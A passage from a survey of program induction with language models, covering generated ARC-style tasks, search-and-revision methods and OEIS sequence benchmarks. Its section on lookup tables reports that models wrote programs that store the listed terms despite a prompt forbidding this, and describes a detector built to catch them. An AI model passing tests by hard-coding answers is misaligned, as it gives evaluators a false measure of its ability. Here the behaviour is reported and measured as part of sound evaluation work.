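The money paid for human testing and review, which a generator doesn't provide. A task was kept only if at least two people had solved at least one of its test grids within two tries, which is evidence that an ordinary person can work out each rule. Reviewers compared the remaining tasks and removed overlaps, defined as pairs that a single program would probably solve. They also divided the tasks between the public and hidden sets so that average human accuracy on the two sets differed by no more than one percentage point.

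The $32 and the thousandth of a second are not directly comparable, because re-ARC supplies another example of a rule that is already public, while a new ARC-AGI-2 task has a new rule.

This also limits how much a generator can help with leaks. The first ARC had 100 hidden tasks, and its organisers used the same 100 in four competitions from 2020 to 2024. They estimate that they gave out about 10,000 scores on these tasks, each of which revealed a little about the hidden set. With a generator, they could have drawn a new set every time. But new grids help little if the rule itself has leaked, because a model that has memorised the rule can apply it to any of them. The generator has to sample a new rule, which re-ARC and ARC-GEN can't do.

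### Difficulty settings

A tester can make tasks harder with longer rules, more steps or fewer demonstrations, although too few demonstrations make a task ambiguous. Ten grid operations give ten rules with one step, 100 with two and 1,000 with three, but many of these are equivalent because, for example, two left-right flips cancel out.

Hodel controls difficulty with an interval between 0 and 1, which restricts the range of every quantity that tends to make a grid harder. If the height can range from 1 to 30, the interval from 1/3 to 1 allows heights from 10 to 30. If there can be two to five objects, the interval from 0 to 1/2 allows two or three. This control is limited because the quantities interfere with each other. For example, a grid can't hold the largest number of objects if each object also has the largest size.

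A setting labelled "hard" does not always make the rule harder to find. Stojanovski and colleagues gave most of their generators an easy and a hard configuration. For number sequences, the hard one raises the largest allowed value from 100 to 500 and shows 5 to 10 terms instead of 4 to 8, but keeps the same limit on the rule's complexity. Larger numbers did not slow down Ganeshan's learner, and extra terms can only help, so the rules are probably no harder to infer even though the arithmetic is harder. In the task with single rows of cells, the hard configuration also lengthens the rows from 10–30 cells to 25–50 but still gives three demonstrations.

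### Generators written by language models

Writing forty lines of code for each of 400 puzzles is a lot of work for one person, but language models can now do much of it. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write generators and verifiers for reasoning puzzles. It started with about 100 topics, such as "graph coloring" and "pattern recognition", and prompted the model for eight different tasks on each.

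In one of the resulting tasks, the model must find the path with the lowest total through a grid of digits, moving only right or down. The generator makes a square grid whose side length is the difficulty level plus two. The verifier computes the lowest total itself and compares it with the model's reply.

The same model then checked the tasks and rejected incomplete code, unclear questions and puzzles with a loophole. Each task also needed either a verifier that worked without a stored answer or a puzzle that was much easier to solve by computer than by hand. A task that failed got one revision. The model then tried to solve instances at five difficulty levels, and the researchers dropped any task on which its success rate did not fall clearly as the level rose. This removed many tasks that were trivial or impossible. Of roughly 800 tasks, 418 remained, and their generators produced 16,000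 training problems with no further calls to the model.

These puzzles state their rules in words, so most of them are not program induction. They also carry the risk that a bug in the verifier makes it reject a right answer. For example, the path with the lowest total weight is the right answer to a pathfinding question even if the verifier's code computes a different one. Induction tasks avoid this risk because the sampled program defines the right answer, so its output can't be incorrect, although the program can be dull or impossible to guess.

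*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets a model invent tasks for its own training, including induction tasks. The model writes a Python program and an input. The system runs the program twice and keeps it if both runs return the same output without errors and the program uses no forbidden packages. For an induction task, the model writes new inputs and a short description for a stored program. It then has to reconstruct the program from the description and half of the input-output pairs, and the system tests the result on the other half as well.

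The tasks include a description because infinitely many programs fit the example pairs. The description makes the tasks fairer, but it also makes them somewhat more like ordinary coding from instructions.

The model earns a reward for inventing tasks of the right difficulty. The reward is zero if the model always or never solves the task, and otherwise one minus its success rate. A task it solves in one attempt out of eight earns 0.875, while one it solves in seven out of eight earns 0.125. This formula is flawed for induction because an ambiguous task that the model solves once in eight tries by luck also earns 0.875.

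### What the low price leaves out

A generator can only test rules that its language can express. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) builds grid tasks from a layout that arranges objects on the grid, a selector that picks some of them, and an action that changes the ones picked. In one task the layout is a hollow rectangle among scattered cells, the selector picks the cells inside the rectangle, and the action turns them green. Replacing the selector with "above a certain object" gives a different task.

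This produces thousands of tasks, but none that needs a selector that hasn't been written yet. A model that has learned the list of parts also has an easier job than a person seeing the puzzle for the first time, because it only has to find the right combination. Partly for this reason, Chollet and colleagues had people make every ARC task. They wanted no two tasks to follow the same logic.

Random rules can also differ from the ones people care about. Most sequences in the OEIS, for example, follow no recurrence of the kind Ganeshan tested, so a model could do very well on generated recurrences and still fail on most of the sequences that mathematicians have thought worth recording.

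Some tasks are also ambiguous, so a model can lose marks for a good answer. An automatic filter catches some of these by checking whether other rules in the task's language fit the examples, but a model that writes Python may find a sensible rule outside that language. Mondorf and colleagues read all 1,600 tasks in their benchmark and corrected the 6.2% (about 100) that they found inconsistent or ambiguous. Without those corrections, even a perfect solver might have lost several points, which matters when the best models are a few points apart.

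Other projects also rely on human checks. *PotARCin* (2026) presents hand-designed grid tasks, each with its own generator. Before a task was accepted, a team member other than its author looked through at least 50 generated examples, and at least one colleague had to solve it. These checks cost much less than 515 paid sessions, but they are weaker evidence that a stranger could find the rule. Hodel wanted most people who had seen the original examples to be able to solve any new one within three guesses, but notes that nothing guarantees this.

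### Training on generated tasks

The same generators can supply training data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. A verifier can give the reward automatically, so the supply of training tasks is practically unlimited. The table shows the effect on some small models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, with all scores in percentages.

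| Training tasks | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Six mathematics benchmarks | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Three coding benchmarks | 56.6 | 61.6 |
| ReSyn | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 65.9 | 75.2 |
| ReSyn | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K (school word problems) | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| ReSyn | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 9.8 | 14.0 |
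| Reasoning Gym, mathematics | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | MATH (competition problems) | 48.5 | 58.2 |
| Reasoning Gym, mathematics | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | GSM8K | 76.2 | 76.7 |
| Reasoning Gym, algebra | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Reasoning Gym's ARC tasks | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| Reasoning Gym, games | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Reasoning Gym's ARC tasks | 6.5 | 4.3 |

Absolute Zero improved a model's mathematics without training it on any mathematics problems. Zhao and colleagues gave the model one example to start from, a function that returns its input unchanged, and it made up the rest. A version that started from the general Qwen2.5-7B gained 10.9 points in mathematics and 3.2 in coding. Models trained on coding problems that people had collected gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. But Absolute Zero trained on three kinds of task at once: finding a program (induction), predicting a program's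 output, and finding an input that gives a certain output. We can't tell from the totals how much the induction tasks contributed.

Some of the other gains are weaker evidence than they appear. ReSyn's topics came partly from BIG-Bench Hard, because the researchers showed a model one problem from each part of that benchmark and asked for keywords, so the two mathematics tests are better evidence of transfer. Reasoning Gym's half-point gain on GSM8K is smaller than the standard error of 1.2 points. The same training improved a Llama model of similar size by only 1.1 points on MATH, compared with 9.7 for Qwen.

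Training on one of Reasoning Gym's categories often raised scores in others by a large amount. Training on algorithmic tasks, for example, raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9%. The ARC tasks are the exception in the table. Their scores fell only slightly and were already very low, so the falls are little evidence that training did harm, but there is no sign that practice at algebra or games helps a model find grid rules.

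Training directly on grid tasks works better, but it has limits. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on examples from ARC-TGI, a collection of 461 generators that people have checked. In more than 1,000 runs, the models could reach high accuracy on new examples of the rules they had trained on, though some rules remained much harder than others. Accuracy dropped sharply when the rule stayed the same and only the grid size changed, which suggests that the models had not learned the rule itself.

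Generated data can still help with unfamiliar rules. The team that won the 2025 ARC Prize, with 24% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, used it heavily. Their system also trained further on each task's demonstrations before answering, so it's unclear how much the generated data contributed to the score.

New rules seem to help transfer more than new examples of the same rules. He et al. trained three models on about 16,000 problems each and varied only how many tasks the problems came from. The model trained on 400 tasks, with 40 problems from each, scored 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard. The models trained on 100 and 25 tasks scored 69.9% and 71.2%, respectively.

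## How does a language model turn examples into a program?

The simplest method is to show the model the demonstrations, ask for a program and submit whatever it writes. This rarely works on hard tasks with a small model. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) tried it on 400 public ARC puzzles with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The model solved 1.5% of the puzzles with one attempt at each, and 12.9% with 6,000 attempts at each.

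Extra attempts help because a computer can test each program on the demonstrations and throw away the failures:

```
input:   the demonstrations, a budget of K programs
repeat:
    ask the model for a program
    run it on every demonstration
    keep it if all the outputs are right
stop:    after K programs
return:  one of the programs kept
```

The model picks its words partly at random, so each request can produce a different program. If every attempt has the same probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 - (1 - p)^k. With p = 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 500. With p = 0.01%, it is only 5% for 500 attempts and 55% for 8,000.

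### Eight thousand programs per puzzle

*Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) used this method on 100 of the public ARC test puzzles. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was given each puzzle as an image and in several text formats, along with human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. It then wrote about 5,000 Python programs per puzzle.

Doubling the number of programs tried solved about 3% more of the puzzles each time. A wide spread of difficulty would explain this. If a single attempt solves a puzzle with probability p, the puzzle takes about 1/p attempts, so each doubling brings in puzzles on which a single attempt is half as likely to succeed. If each halving of p covers about the same number of puzzles, every doubling adds about the same number of solved puzzles.

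Better prompts greatly reduced the number of samples needed to reach a given accuracy. With 1,024 programs per puzzle, Greenblatt solved 25% of the puzzles using the first prompt and 30% using the best one. Using all the prompts together, with 5,120 programs per puzzle, raised this to 37%. Greenblatt estimates that the first prompt alone would have needed around 43,000 programs to match that.

Revising programs produced the largest gain. Greenblatt picked the 12 programs per puzzle whose outputs were closest to the correct grids, showed GPT-4o how they differed, and asked for a corrected program. About 3,000 such requests per puzzle raised the score from 37% to 50%. Since each doubling of the number of programs added 3 points, writing 3,000 more from scratch would have added only about 2 points.

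The project cost around $40,000 in OpenAI fees, including experiments. The 50% score has a standard error of 5 points and was measured with three guesses allowed per puzzle. The puzzles were on the internet, so GPT-4o had probably seen them in training, but this doesn't seem to have mattered much. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark and uses unpublished tasks for its leaderboard, reports a score of 43% for a version with 2,048 programs per puzzle.

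### Stating the rule in words

To write a correct program, the model has to work out the rule and also code it. Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Search*, split these into separate steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 64 hypotheses about the rule in plain English.
2. GPT-4 condenses them into eight.
3. GPT-4 writes eight programs for each of the eight.
4. The system runs the programs on the demonstrations. If none fits, GPT-4 revises them after seeing their errors and wrong outputs, for up to three rounds.
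5. The system stops at a program that fits every demonstration. If there is none after the last round, it uses the program that fits the most.

On 100 ARC training puzzles, which are easier than the test puzzles, this method solved 30%. GPT-4 solved 23% when it wrote 64 programs without hypotheses, and 17% when it predicted the output grids directly. Adding hypotheses without programs raised that 17% only to 19%.

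The 7-point gain over programs alone looks like a benefit of using words, but the full method also includes revision, which Wang and colleagues don't mention for the version without hypotheses. They did test the method with and without revision (all scores are percentages):

| Source of the hypotheses | No revision | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, condensed to eight | 24 | 30 |
| GPT-4, with a person choosing a correct one | 26 | 33 |
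| A person | 38 | 45 |

Without revision, GPT-4's condensed hypotheses scored 24%, one point more than programs alone, so most of the gain on these grids may have come from revision. The evidence that hypotheses help is stronger on 100 tasks that turn one list of numbers into another. GPT-4 solved 59% of these when it wrote 64 programs without hypotheses, and 69% when it wrote one program for each of 64 hypotheses. On text-editing tasks, both approaches solved 94.3%.

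Both steps often failed on the grids. For 51 of the 100 puzzles, none of GPT-4's 64 hypotheses was right. For the other 49, a person picked out a correct hypothesis, and GPT-4 turned it into a correct program for 33. GPT-4 can misinterpret even a good description. One person's description mentioned a "color pattern" on the left of the grid, and GPT-4 interpreted this as the first three columns. GPT-4's own description of the same puzzle mentioned a 3x3 coloured square, and it wrote a correct program from that description.

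The filter in step 2 saves money. Testing one hypothesis cost up to $1.50, so testing all 64 would have cost up to $96 per puzzle, compared with $12 for eight. But the condensed hypotheses were sometimes too vague or didn't include the correct one.

### Revising a rule until it fits

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, put revision at the centre of their method:

```
input:   the demonstrations, N rules per round, at most T rounds
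repeat:
    ask the model for N rules
    run each rule on the demonstrations
    pick the rule that gets the most of them right
    stop if it gets all of them right, or after T rounds
    show the model the demonstrations that the rule got wrong,
        with the expected and actual outputs
```

They tested GPT-4 on list functions, on translating commands from an invented language after seeing 14 examples, and on 5-by-5 grids. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which every held-out case was correct.

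| Method | Lists | Invented language | Small grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 39.6 | 0.0 | 13.8 |
| One rule, one round | 42.4 | 46.0 | 3.8 |
| Five rules, one round | 52.4 | 70.0 | 9.2 |
| One rule, up to three rounds | 52.8 | 95.0 | 6.9 |
| Five rules, up to three rounds | 61.2 | 85.0 | 14.6 |
| Five rules, three rounds, GPT-4 applies the rules | 52.0 | 0.0 | 9.2 |

On lists, revising one rule worked as well as sampling five at once, and doing both worked better than either. But in the invented language, sampling five rules per round worked worse than sampling one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that picking the rule that scores best on the examples may favour rules that fit them too closely.

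The last row of the table shows how much the loop depends on applying the rules correctly. When GPT-4 applied the rules itself and gave itself feedback, it solved none of the translation tasks. It could propose good rules but couldn't reliably apply them.

### Evolving programs

Evolutionary search keeps many programs in play and spends most of its effort on the best ones. Berman, in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, describes a version from late 2024:

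1. Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from Anthropic, writes a first generation of Python functions.
2. The system ranks them by the number of demonstrations they get entirely right, and then by the number of correct cells in the others.
3. The best functions become parents. Sonnet sees each one with its mistakes and writes several new versions.
4. The new functions are ranked in turn, and the process repeats.
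5. It stops when a function fits all the demonstrations, or after four generations.

This ranking can discard useful ideas. Suppose 30 functions solve the first two demonstrations and one other function solves only the third. If the ten best become parents, the function that solves the third is lost. Berman therefore also used prompts that combined several parents, chosen so that each demonstration was solved by at least one of them where possible. These prompts are longer and more expensive, and models can miss details in them, so Berman ran both kinds.

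The system wrote up to 500 functions per puzzle and scored 53.6% on 100 unpublished tasks, a result that ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* lists as verified. The contest allowed entrants to spend up to $10,000 on 500 puzzles, or $20 each.

Berman also tested whether using several generations helped. With 200 requests per puzzle, four generations of 50 functions solved 45 of 60 training puzzles, and a single generation of 200 solved 42. Nineteen of the 45 solutions came from the later generations, but the single generation solved most of those puzzles too, or solved others instead. A difference of three puzzles could easily be luck.

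Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* (2025) replaced Python programs with instructions in English. Grok 4, a model from xAI, wrote 30 sets of instructions for each puzzle. The system graded each set by having another copy of Grok 4 follow it on the demonstrations. If none worked, Grok 4 revised the best five individually, then wrote five more from a prompt that combined the best ones. The system scored 79.6% on the first ARC at $8.42 per task, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

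Berman made the change because many ARC-AGI-2 rules were too awkward to express in Python. Doing so gives up the reliable interpreter that mattered so much in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, so it only makes sense with a model that can follow its own instructions fairly well. Those instructions are also not a program in the usual sense, because a computer can't run them without the model.

### Training the model on programs

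All of these methods leave the model itself unchanged. Li and Ellis instead trained models for the task, using data that they made as follows:

1. Start with a small set of example problems and their programs, such as 50 list functions.
2. Show some of them to a language model and ask for new programs and inputs.
3. Run each new program to get the outputs.
4. Train a model to write the program when it sees only the inputs and outputs.

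The trained model then samples programs and keeps those that fit the examples. This took a few minutes per problem on one graphics processor. Li and Ellis found that a program's length poorly predicted how many samples were needed to find it. The probability the trained model assigned to the program given the examples was a better predictor than either length or the probability it assigned without them. So the model was using the examples, rather than sampling common programs until one fit.

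Performance fell when the test problems differed from the training data. On a difficult set of text-editing problems, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 76% when its training data came from similar problems and 59% when the data came from an easier collection.

Li and Ellis recovered part of the lost performance without having any solutions to the new kind of problem. The model attempted some of the new problems, and they added any program that fit the examples to the starting set. They then generated new training data from the larger set, trained the model again and repeated the process. This raised scores by around 10 percentage points or more in each of three domains. In one of them, where programs draw pictures with a moving pen, it roughly tripled the number of problems solved. But the model still failed on problems very unlike any it had solved, because it never found a first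 solution to learn from.

Pourcel and colleagues' SOAR system combines this kind of training with evolutionary search. For each puzzle, the model writes 3,000 programs and then makes 3,000 revisions, mostly of the programs that fit the most demonstrations. Either phase ends early if 100 programs fit all the demonstrations. The system then trains the model on a selection of its programs and successful revisions, and the search starts again with the improved model.

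Even failed programs are useful for training. Suppose the task in a puzzle is to flip a grid left to right, and the model writes a program that turns it upside down. The program is wrong for this puzzle but correct for a puzzle with the same inputs and upside-down outputs. SOAR runs the program to get those outputs and adds the new puzzle to the training data.

A model with 14 billion parameters solved 29.3% of the 400 ARC training puzzles with 3,000 samples per puzzle. Training it only on correct programs raised this to 34.7%. Training it on a mix of its best and worst programs, with new outputs for the failures, gave 36.5%.

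The next table shows the percentage of the 400 public test puzzles that three of the models solved.

| Model | One program | 6,000 programs | 3,000 programs and 3,000 revisions | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 14.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.5 | 12.9 | 25.3 | 44.4 |
| Mistral-Large-2 (123B) | 2.5 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 45.5 |

Revision helped every model a lot, and training helped even more. Training takes only about 5% of the computing used in each round. Giving the untrained 7B model twice as many attempts did not make it match the trained one.

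Part of the 7B model's gain came from training on other models' programs. It reached 19.9% when it trained on its own programs, and 33.0% when it trained on programs from all five models in the study, four of them larger. The rest of the gain came from two further rounds of practice on the test puzzles, using the demonstrations but not the hidden answers. Combining the programs of all five models, 30,000 per puzzle, gave the best score of 52%.

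### Letting a conventional search do the work

Sometimes the program has to be in a domain-specific language. Language models have seen little code in such languages, so they often use functions that don't exist. A conventional search avoids this problem because it builds programs only from the language's own operations, but there are far too many combinations to try.

Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith (2026), in *NARCISSUS*, use a model's flawed programs to decide which combinations to try first. The system works in these steps:

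1. Ask the model for a few programs, for example 25 per task.
2. Replace any part that breaks the language's rules with a gap.
3. Save fragments that occur more than once, so that the search can insert them in one step.
4. Build new programs piece by piece, trying the most promising pieces first.
5. Stop at a program that fits all the examples, or after a million programs or 300 seconds.

The search doesn't use the model after the first step. It chooses an operation for a gap in an unfinished program by adding up three scores for each option. Suppose the model has written ten programs. Four of them have the same operations leading down to the gap as the unfinished program, and three of those four put a flip there, so the flip scores 3/4 for context. Six of the ten contain a flip somewhere, which adds 0.6. The third score is a bonus of 1 plus an amount that is higher if the new program is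 about as long as the model's programs. If that amount is 0.8, the flip gets 0.75 + 0.6 + 1.8 = 3.15. An operation that appears in none of the ten programs would get 1.8, so the search tries it later but never rules it out.

The guaranteed bonus matters when the model's programs are bad. On 587 tasks that manipulate binary numbers, the system solved 350 and an unguided search solved 302. A search with an older kind of guidance, based only on how often the model uses each operation, solved at most 102 because it effectively excluded operations the model had missed.

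The value of the other scores depends on the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote short programs, and removing the context score cut the number of text tasks solved from 45.8 to 24.0 out of 100, averaged over five runs. GPT-4o wrote programs about three times as long, which rarely shared the same context. The score for reusing fragments mattered more for these longer programs, and removing it cut the number of tasks solved from 51.4 to 31.4 out of 70.

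The system solved 40 of 100 ARC tasks, while the model's own valid programs solved 13 and the unguided search solved 4. These figures are not comparable with SOAR's 52%, because Hinnerichs and colleagues count a task as solved when a program fits the given examples, even if it fails on a held-out grid.

Asking the model to correct its programs hardly helped. On an easier set of 160 grid tasks, correction let it solve only one more. Revision helped Greenblatt much more, probably because GPT-4o was writing Python, a language it could write well.

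### Choosing among programs that fit

Li and Ellis picked at random among the consistent programs. Greenblatt took a vote, running each consistent program on the test grid and using the most common outputs as guesses. Programs with different code can produce the same output, so voting doesn't require deciding whether they are equivalent. However, it requires the new input and selects an output rather than a program.

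SOAR's vote also includes programs that fit only some of the demonstrations. The score of each output is

```
number of programs + 1000 × their average accuracy on the demonstrations
```

One program that fits every example gives its output a score of 1,001. If 400 programs with an average accuracy of 50% agree on another output, that output scores 900 and ranks lower. With 600 such programs, it would score 1,100 and rank higher. SOAR can submit both outputs because ARC allows two guesses. Imbue (2026), which used evolutionary search on ARC-AGI-2, likewise submits the two best-scoring different outputs.

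Better selection could still add several points. SOAR's combined models found the right output for 57.25% of the test puzzles but submitted it for only 52%. On the training puzzles, the average gap for its individual models was 9.5 points.

Another option is to choose the shortest program, following the minimum description length principle, but none of the grid systems here chooses its final answer that way. When SOAR selects training data, it favors shorter programs among equally accurate ones to keep the model's later programs short and quick to generate.

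A second model, or a second request to the same one, can also judge the candidates. Wang and colleagues did this before writing any code, by having GPT-4 condense its 64 hypotheses. When a person chose a correct hypothesis instead, the score rose from 30% to 33%, so a better judge would have helped little there. Li and Ellis mention models trained to rank programs but do not use one.

Selection matters more on some tasks than on others. Wang and colleagues found only one program that fitted all the demonstrations of a grid puzzle but failed the test. Such failures were common on CodeARC, which has rare special cases. A wrong program is less likely to match several grids by accident, because each grid has many cells that must all be right.

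### What reasoning models and coding agents changed

Reinforcement learning has trained reasoning models to work through a problem at length before they answer. Within a single response, they can propose a rule, check it against the demonstrations and try another. In Pourcel and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 38.3% of the public ARC test puzzles with one program per puzzle, and o3-mini solved 33% the same way. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B needed 6,000 programs and revisions per puzzle to reach 25.3%.

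The hand-built systems quickly lost their lead on the first ARC. Two weeks after Berman's 53.6%, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, but cost about $200 per task. By the summer of 2025, Grok 4 alone scored about 68% for around $1 per task, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*.

A refinement loop around a reasoning model can still help. Berman's system raised Grok 4's score on the first ARC by about 12 points, at roughly eight times the cost. On ARC-AGI-2, it raised the score from about 16% to 29.4%. ARC Prize called these loops the central theme of progress in 2025. Imbue's 2026 system still combines several of the older ideas. It shows a reasoning model a parent program and its output with the wrong cells highlighted, and the model describes the rule in words before writing a new program.

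A coding agent is a model that can write files, run code, read the results and decide what to do next. Given a set of demonstrations, it can write a program, run it, inspect the mistakes and revise it, without a preset number of rounds. It can also write its own search procedure, or print part of a grid to check a detail. This removes much of the work of building earlier systems, which needed separate prompts for writing, revising and combining programs.

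Chan and Cotterell's results with small models on CodeARC showed that leaving these decisions to the model is not always better. Stronger models may need less help, but an agent that stops at the first program that fits the examples has not compared it with any other. Running several agents separately and voting on their outputs provides that comparison, but takes several times as much compute.

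## How well do models find the rule behind a number sequence?

Most tests with number sequences take them from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database. It had 391,710 entries in January 2026, according to *IntSeqBERT* (Nakasho, 2026), and grows by about 30 a day. Each entry gives the first terms of a sequence and a name that defines it, often with comments. Some entries are also labelled "easy" or "hard". The database gives testers a very large, free supply of problems with answers, and many of the sequences have interested a mathematician.

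The answers are also public, and probably in the training data of most language models. A model that continues 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 with 132 may have worked out a rule or memorised the Catalan numbers. There is good evidence that models from 2025 can write a program for most "easy" sequences when given the definition, but much less evidence that they can infer the rule from the terms alone.

### Earlier systems

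Before language models could write code well, researchers trained neural networks specifically on sequences. In 2022, Stéphane d'Ascoli and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to read a sequence and output a recurrence for it. Ganeshan notes that they tested the networks on part of the OEIS.

*FACT* (Belcak, Kastrati and colleagues, 2022) presents a collection of 3.6 million sequences. About 341,000 come from the OEIS, and random formulas generated the rest. The collection includes OEIS sequences because the shortest rule is not always the one people want. Most people would continue 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 with 8, for the Fibonacci numbers, but a chemist might continue it with 9, because the same numbers count the alkanes with each successive number of carbon atoms.

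FACT has five tasks, none of which requires a network to state a rule. In one, the network must decide whether one run of numbers continues another. The best network was right 98.4% of the time on generated sequences and 86.9% on OEIS sequences, compared with 50% for guessing.

Predicting the exact next term is much harder. Nakasho trained transformers on about 220,000 OEIS sequences and tested them on the last listed term of 10,000 others. A standard transformer got 2.59% right, partly because it had no symbols for numbers above 19,999. A second version, which also received each term's remainders when divided by every number from 2 to 101, got 19.09%. It correctly predicted 68% of the terms below 100, but only 0.3% of those between 100,000 and 10^20. These networks were small and trained on a single consumer graphics card. They also had to get every digit right themselves, whereas a program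 such as 3**n + 1 is the same length whether the term has two digits or fifty.

Another line of work searches for programs. Gauthier and Urban (2022), in *Learning Program Synthesis for Integer Sequences from Scratch*, started without any human-written solutions. Their system works roughly like this:

```
start:   build random programs in a small language
repeat:
    run each program and look up its output in the OEIS
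    for every sequence found, keep the shortest program
    train a neural network on the sequences and their programs
    use the network to guide the next search
```

If a program generates any sequence in the encyclopedia, even one the search wasn't working on, the system has solved that sequence and can learn from the solution.

The first version found programs for 43,516 sequences. *Alien Coding* (Gauthier, Olšák and Urban, 2023) then treated the problem as translating sequences into programs, and found programs for more than 78,000, about a fifth of the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences as of January 2026.

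All of these programs reproduce the listed terms, but an entry lists only finitely many, so some programs may go wrong later. *Sequencelib* (Moreira, 2026) used this earlier work to define more than 25,000 OEIS sequences in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and to prove more than 1.6 million theorems about their values. Proofs about particular terms don't establish that a program follows the OEIS definition for every n.

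### Writing a program from the definition

*Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks* (O'Malley, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 1,000 OEIS sequences, but it mostly measures coding from a description rather than program induction. Of these sequences, 500 are labelled "easy" and 500 "hard". Half of each group are among the oldest in the OEIS, and the other half were added after July 2024, which made them less likely to be in the models' training data.

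The model has to write a Python program that reads n and prints the nth term, using only Python's standard library. O'Malley and colleagues ran the programs twice, with time limits of 0.5 and 4 seconds, and compared the results with the OEIS.

The prompt contains the sequence's name and comments from the OEIS, but not a list of its terms. (The paper's discussion section contradicts this about the comments, but the name alone usually defines the sequence.)

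One of the recent sequences, according to its name, consists of the primes that have both a square and a cube, as two different numbers, before the next prime. It begins 7, 23, 113. The numbers 8 and 9 lie between 7 and 11, 25 and 27 lie between 23 and 29, and 121 and 125 lie between 113 and 127. Few people would guess the rule from those three terms, but turning the name into a program is routine. Part of the difficulty is making the program fast enough. OpenAI's o3 wrote one that stored the primes it had found and used them to test later numbers. Llama 405B, an open model from Meta, wrote one that kept repeating the same work and ran out of time. O'Malley and colleagues call this program correct, but it accepts only a square followed by a larger cube, so it leaves out 7, where the cube 8 comes before the square 9.

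The table gives results for the recent sequences with the 4-second limit, in percentages. "Perfect" means every tested term was right. "Table" is the share of programs the test flagged as lookup tables, which score zero.

| Model | Easy: perfect | Easy: table | Hard: perfect | Hard: table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68.4 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 12.0 |
| o4-mini | 66.4 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 22.0 |
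| GPT-5 | 56.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 22.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 28.8 | 8.0 | 1.2 | 17.6 |

The prompt already states the rules behind the hard sequences, so low scores on them are not evidence that models can't find rules. Many of these sequences are hard to compute even for an expert. One consists of Ramsey numbers, where the kth term is the smallest number of people that must include either three mutual acquaintances or k mutual strangers. It took a massive computer search just to rule out 42 as the tenth term, so no model could reasonably be expected to compute that term in four seconds of Python.

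Models often got part of a hard sequence right. On average, o3 earned 29.7% of the available marks on the hard sequences, but it got full marks on only 11 of the 250. The longer time limit raised that number only from 9 to 11.

GPT-5 is newer than o3 but did worse on the easy sequences. GPT-5 Pro was perfect on only 32.8% of them, even though it uses more computing per answer than GPT-5. O'Malley and colleagues don't explain the drop. It may have more to do with how they ran these models than with the models' ability to write such programs.

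### Catching lookup tables

The encyclopedia lists only a limited number of terms for each sequence, so a program that stores them all can pass the test without computing anything. The prompt forbids such programs, but models still wrote them, especially for hard sequences.

To catch such programs, O'Malley and colleagues had GPT-4o read the code. One of the researchers labelled a set of programs by hand without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts, and the two agreed on 86% of the programs. The team then added six labelled examples to GPT-4o's instructions, and agreement rose to 95% on a new set.

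The detector is accurate enough to show that lookup tables were common on hard sequences, but not to compare the models on easy ones. It flagged six of o3's 250 programs for recent easy sequences. If it were wrong about 5% of programs, it would misjudge 12 or 13 of the 250, so all six could be false alarms. But it flagged 94 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 250 programs for recent hard sequences, far more than a 5% error rate would explain.

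Some cases are also a matter of opinion. A program needs to store the first two terms of a recurrence, but it might store the first ten, which is probably more than it needs.

On hard sequences, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both used lookup tables more often for old entries than for recent ones. The rate was 47.2% for old entries and 22.0% for recent ones with Gemini, and 55.0% and 37.6% with Claude. The prompt doesn't list the terms, so a model has to recall them or work them out before it writes the program. The higher rates for old entries suggest that the models recall at least some of the stored terms, since famous old sequences are easier to recall.

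Remembering a sequence's terms did not raise scores much, because a program scores zero if it is found to store the terms in a lookup table. o3 got perfect scores on 74.6% of the old easy sequences and 68.4% of the recent ones. The gap could come from training data, but the oldest easy sequences may also be easier to program.

A tester who has the target rule as a program doesn't need a detector for stored terms, because they can check the model on terms far beyond any it could have stored. This isn't possible for many OEIS sequences because nobody has computed more terms.

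### Recognising a sequence

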